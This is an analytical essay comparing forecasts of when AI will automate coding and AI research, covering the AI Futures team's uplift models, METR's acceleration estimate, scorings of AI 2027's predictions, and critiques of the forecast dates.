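Each alternative has some support. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and 1.2 is the higher of the two results from METR's follow-up trial, which METR thinks are too low. The full AI Futures Model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of about 32. So a forecaster can get any date from spring 2027 to spring 2029 from plausible inputs. Still, a two-year range is fairly narrow given how much people disagree about present-day uplift. Exponential growth keeps the range narrow, because starting with twice the excess saves only one doubling.

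The doubling time is harder to defend. Lifland and colleagues calculate that reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly. Starting instead from the 1.5 that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025 would lengthen the uncorrected doubling time from two months to about three.

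Lifland and colleagues recognise that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth is still real unless the bias has been getting worse. That is roughly right, but even a constant bias distorts the growth rate of uplift minus 1. If staff always overstate uplift by a quarter, reports of 1.5 and 4 correspond to true values of 1.2 and 3.2. The true excess over 1 then grew elevenfold, from 0.2 to 2.2, while the reported excess grew only sixfold, from 0.5 to 3. With a constant bias, the true trend would therefore start lower but rise faster than the reported one, and the two errors would partly offset each other in the forecast date. A bias that grew between surveys, which is quite possible at Anthropic, would make the trend look faster than it was.

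### The November forecast

METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the team responded five days later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if METR is right about both the acceleration and AI's share of it, AI had raised the overall rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. The team also used the model to reproduce the AI 2027 scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the reproduction doesn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027, so the team describes the real world as five months ahead of its scenario.

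All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast changed more than the table shows, because a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder. His new forecast therefore implies that an Automated Coder will probably exist by the end of 2027, while his median for that three months earlier was January 2030.

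The team used several methods, and their medians differ by more than a year.

| Method | Median for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's growing uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's records of how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
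| Labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date, only three months away at the time, came from taking the simulations the team had already run and discarding those that didn't match METR's estimate. Few matched, so the remaining simulations are unusual for the model. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the rejected papers in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the remaining simulations had faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

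When a model gave an observed result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They treat METR's estimate as a fact the model should match, although METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3.

The second method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on METR's guess about AI's share. It assumes only that research taste keeps improving at the recent pace, without any further boost from automation. But someone still has to judge how good AI's taste is now and how fast it improves with general capability, and tests of research taste are few and inconsistent. The methods also aren't independent, since most of them use figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff and its AI judges are too generous, several of the dates are too early.

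### How earlier forecasts have scored

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its writers to check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The average pace was about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, nearer 75% by July. In August the team put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one uses and how one averages them.

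The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, and its valuation was behind. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained an error. An average of such different measures is hard to interpret, because a company's valuation is weak evidence of when AI will automate coding.

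In the February grading, the team judged AI's uplift to research to be well behind the scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In November it judged the same kind of uplift to be five months ahead. Some of the reversal probably comes from a change of method, since the February grade used the team's own estimates of how much AI helped researchers, while the November grade used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. AI may also have become much more useful between the two gradings.

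In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey on whether automated AI research would speed up progress. METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

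The groups' forecasts nearly converged when METR asked them to assume AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Neither group thought superhuman scores on RE-Bench would be very informative, since many participants expected such scores by 2027 anyway. This raises some doubt about a forecasting method that starts with RE-Bench, although Lifland and Jurkovic allowed more than two years to close the gaps that remain after it. The exact percentages don't mean much, because there were 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

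METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question the respondents answered. Progress would have to average three times the old pace, which would bring six years' worth in two years. Double the old pace would bring only four years' worth. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he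 still forecast a score of only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 94% in September.

Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect within six months happens in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code fits this rule if one counts only Anthropic's code, 90% of which was AI-written after 18 months, but his forecast covered all code.

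Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, even though the world moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario. This is a good reason to take its writers seriously, but a weaker one to trust their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue, and people who predict those well may still misjudge how long the step from coding to research takes. Some forecasts were also too high, including one survey's prediction of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. Todd also says that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth, which is what he and most others had predicted.

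### Objections to the dates

A common complaint is that these forecasting models depend heavily on guesses. AI Futures itself says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive. The trends it does measure are based on few data points. In April 2025, the evidence for a fast doubling time came from a handful of AI models released since early 2024, and the uplift trend comes from a few staff surveys.

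The team replies that without a written model, forecasters would make the same guesses without stating them. A written model lets critics find a bug, change an input or reject an assumption, and several people have done so. In *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised the blogger titotal's detailed attack on the 2025 model, but added that most claims about AI's future would fail such an examination much sooner, often because someone had made them up. That is a fair defence of publishing a model, though it doesn't make any particular date more reliable.

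The forecasts moved back by years and then forward by years within twelve months. That alone is weak grounds for suspicion, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and the team had said that its dates would move in both directions. Large revisions are also less surprising when the intervals are wide, and in August Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The three revisions of 2026 are more suspicious because they all went the same way, and a forecaster who can predict the direction of her next revision should already have made it. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about everyone who changed their forecasts only after METR's report.

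Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind the November revision. 凤凰网 reports that, according to the team, a public chart supports the 1.9-fold rise in the pace of benchmark scores, but AI's 80% share of the acceleration rests mostly on material only METR has seen. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Naam's main objection is that the forecasts don't match what happens inside companies. At 80% success, the time horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work, and the gap with OpenAI's figures grew between June and October. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. The 80% threshold makes the gap look worse than it is. If a fifth of real tasks fail because the request was impossible or lacked some essential detail, an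 agent can't reach 80% however capable it is. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so they don't seem limited to 12 minutes of work. Naam's data are still a good reason to doubt any forecast based directly on METR's chart. They are weaker evidence against the November forecast, which relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic, a company that has published less of this kind of data.

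Tadepalli (2026) challenges the November forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to doubt that AI could be making Anthropic's researchers as productive as the 1.7-fold figure implies. He had earlier calculated that it would take a sevenfold uplift to explain most of the acceleration. If research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a company with that uplift should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

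OpenAI has asked its researchers a question like this. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In the same formula, losing 30% of compute is as bad as losing an uplift of

0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34,

and the headcount answer gives about 1.3 as well. An uplift of 1.3 would make overall progress only about 10% to 12% faster. The comparison is with GPT-5.2, though, which was already a capable coding model, so the uplift over having no AI must be larger. OpenAI may also simply be getting less out of AI than Anthropic. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be higher than these figures, but not by much. He sees further evidence in Google, which had seemed to be falling behind and then released strong models in late 2026. That would be surprising if the companies with the best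 internal AI were pulling away from everyone else.

Tadepalli also separates the Superhuman AI Researcher from the team's other November forecast, a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's evidence concerns AI research. The faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores is no reason to change the view that a shortage of data, or tasks that are hard to score, will hold AI up in other fields.

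### Slower forecasts

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

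Most forecasts with later dates are older. FutureSearch's forecast of 2033 is from April 2025. Later that year, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough well beyond existing trends. One reason was that models seemed unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by then. The essay also said there was a reasonable case for being more confident about automation by 2033, because steady growth in time horizons made the trend easier to trust.

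Surveys of the wider field give much later dates. In 2023, AI academics' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, whereas in late 2025 an aggregate of prediction markets gave even odds of it by 2030. The 69-year gap between the two survey answers suggests that many respondents hadn't thought much about the question. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
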